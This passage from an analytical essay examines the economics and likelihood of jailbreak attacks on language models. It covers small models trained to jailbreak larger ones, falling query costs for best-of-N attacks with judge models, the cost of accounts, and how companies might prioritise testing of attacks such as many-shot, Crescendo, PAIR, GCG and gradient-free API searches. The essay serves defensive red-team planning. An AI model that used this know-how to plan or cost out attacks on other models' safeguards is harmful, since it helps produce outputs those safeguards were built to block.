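Specialized training might get around this. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, describes "investigator" models with only a billion parameters that learned to jailbreak much larger ones. Training an investigator takes expertise, but using one might not. If people began to share such models, the availability of ready-made tools would predict use better than the attacker's skill or the general ability of the attacker's model.

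Attackers are already delegating more of their work to AI. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database of reported cyberattacks, lists 177 cases involving AI from 2026, up to November 17. In 79 of them, AI carried out part or all of the attack instead of only assisting a person, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025. These cases aren't necessarily jailbreaks, and the database includes only attacks that somebody noticed and published. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The growth in reports is therefore better evidence of a change in attackers' methods than of more harm to the public.

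### Falling prices

Cheaper AI should favor attacks that use a lot of it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents per question in under 18 months.

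The exact rate of decline is uncertain. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real costs. They also find that the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and performance level.

An attacker saves less than these figures suggest, because they track the price of a fixed level of ability. The judge in a best-of-N attack does get cheaper, since last year's judge is still good enough. In the 2024 tests against GPT-4o-mini, the judge cost about $3 per 100 attempts on the whole list of requests. After two years of 13-fold annual declines, it would cost about two cents. But if the judge cost the same for GPT-4o, it made up only about a third of that attack's $8.66. The rest went to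 the target model, and an attacker who always wants the newest model doesn't benefit from falling prices for old ones.

Cheaper queries also don't reduce the cost of accounts. In the earlier account-closure example, new accounts accounted for almost all the cost of a success, so even free queries would barely lower it. Falling query prices help an attacker most when monitoring is weak or the attacker has plenty of stolen accounts.

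They may also reduce the need for jailbreaks. If unrestricted open-weight models follow the same trend, someone whose task needs only last year's level of ability can soon do it cheaply on a model that never refuses. Repeated attempts would then be worthwhile mainly against the newest models, which usually have the strongest defenses.

### What the old split is still good for

The distinction between simple and optimized attacks does reflect one important difference, whether an attack needs access to the model's weights. An outsider can't gain that access by spending more time or money on queries.

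The split can also help a company decide what to test first. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend estimating an attack's likelihood from the resources it requires and the attacker's potential gain, then weighing that likelihood against the damage the attack could do. A team with one week to test a closed chatbot should therefore start with pretexts, copied prompts and automated attacks that need few resources. It can test GCG later, unless the possible damage is so great that even an unlikely attack matters, as with help on biological weapons.

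This advice works only if "simple" means "possible without access to the model's weights". Hand-written prompts, best-of-N, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and PAIR all meet that definition, so a company can't use the distinction to decide which of them to test first. To decide that, it needs to compare the attacks on the other properties, especially how well each one avoids the company's monitoring.

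Attackers can optimize without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients, and assumes they could run much the same search as GCG by trying random changes and keeping the best. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran this kind of search on language models, using output probabilities to choose among the changes. A company that dismissed every optimized attack as unrealistic would miss searches that outsiders can run through its API.
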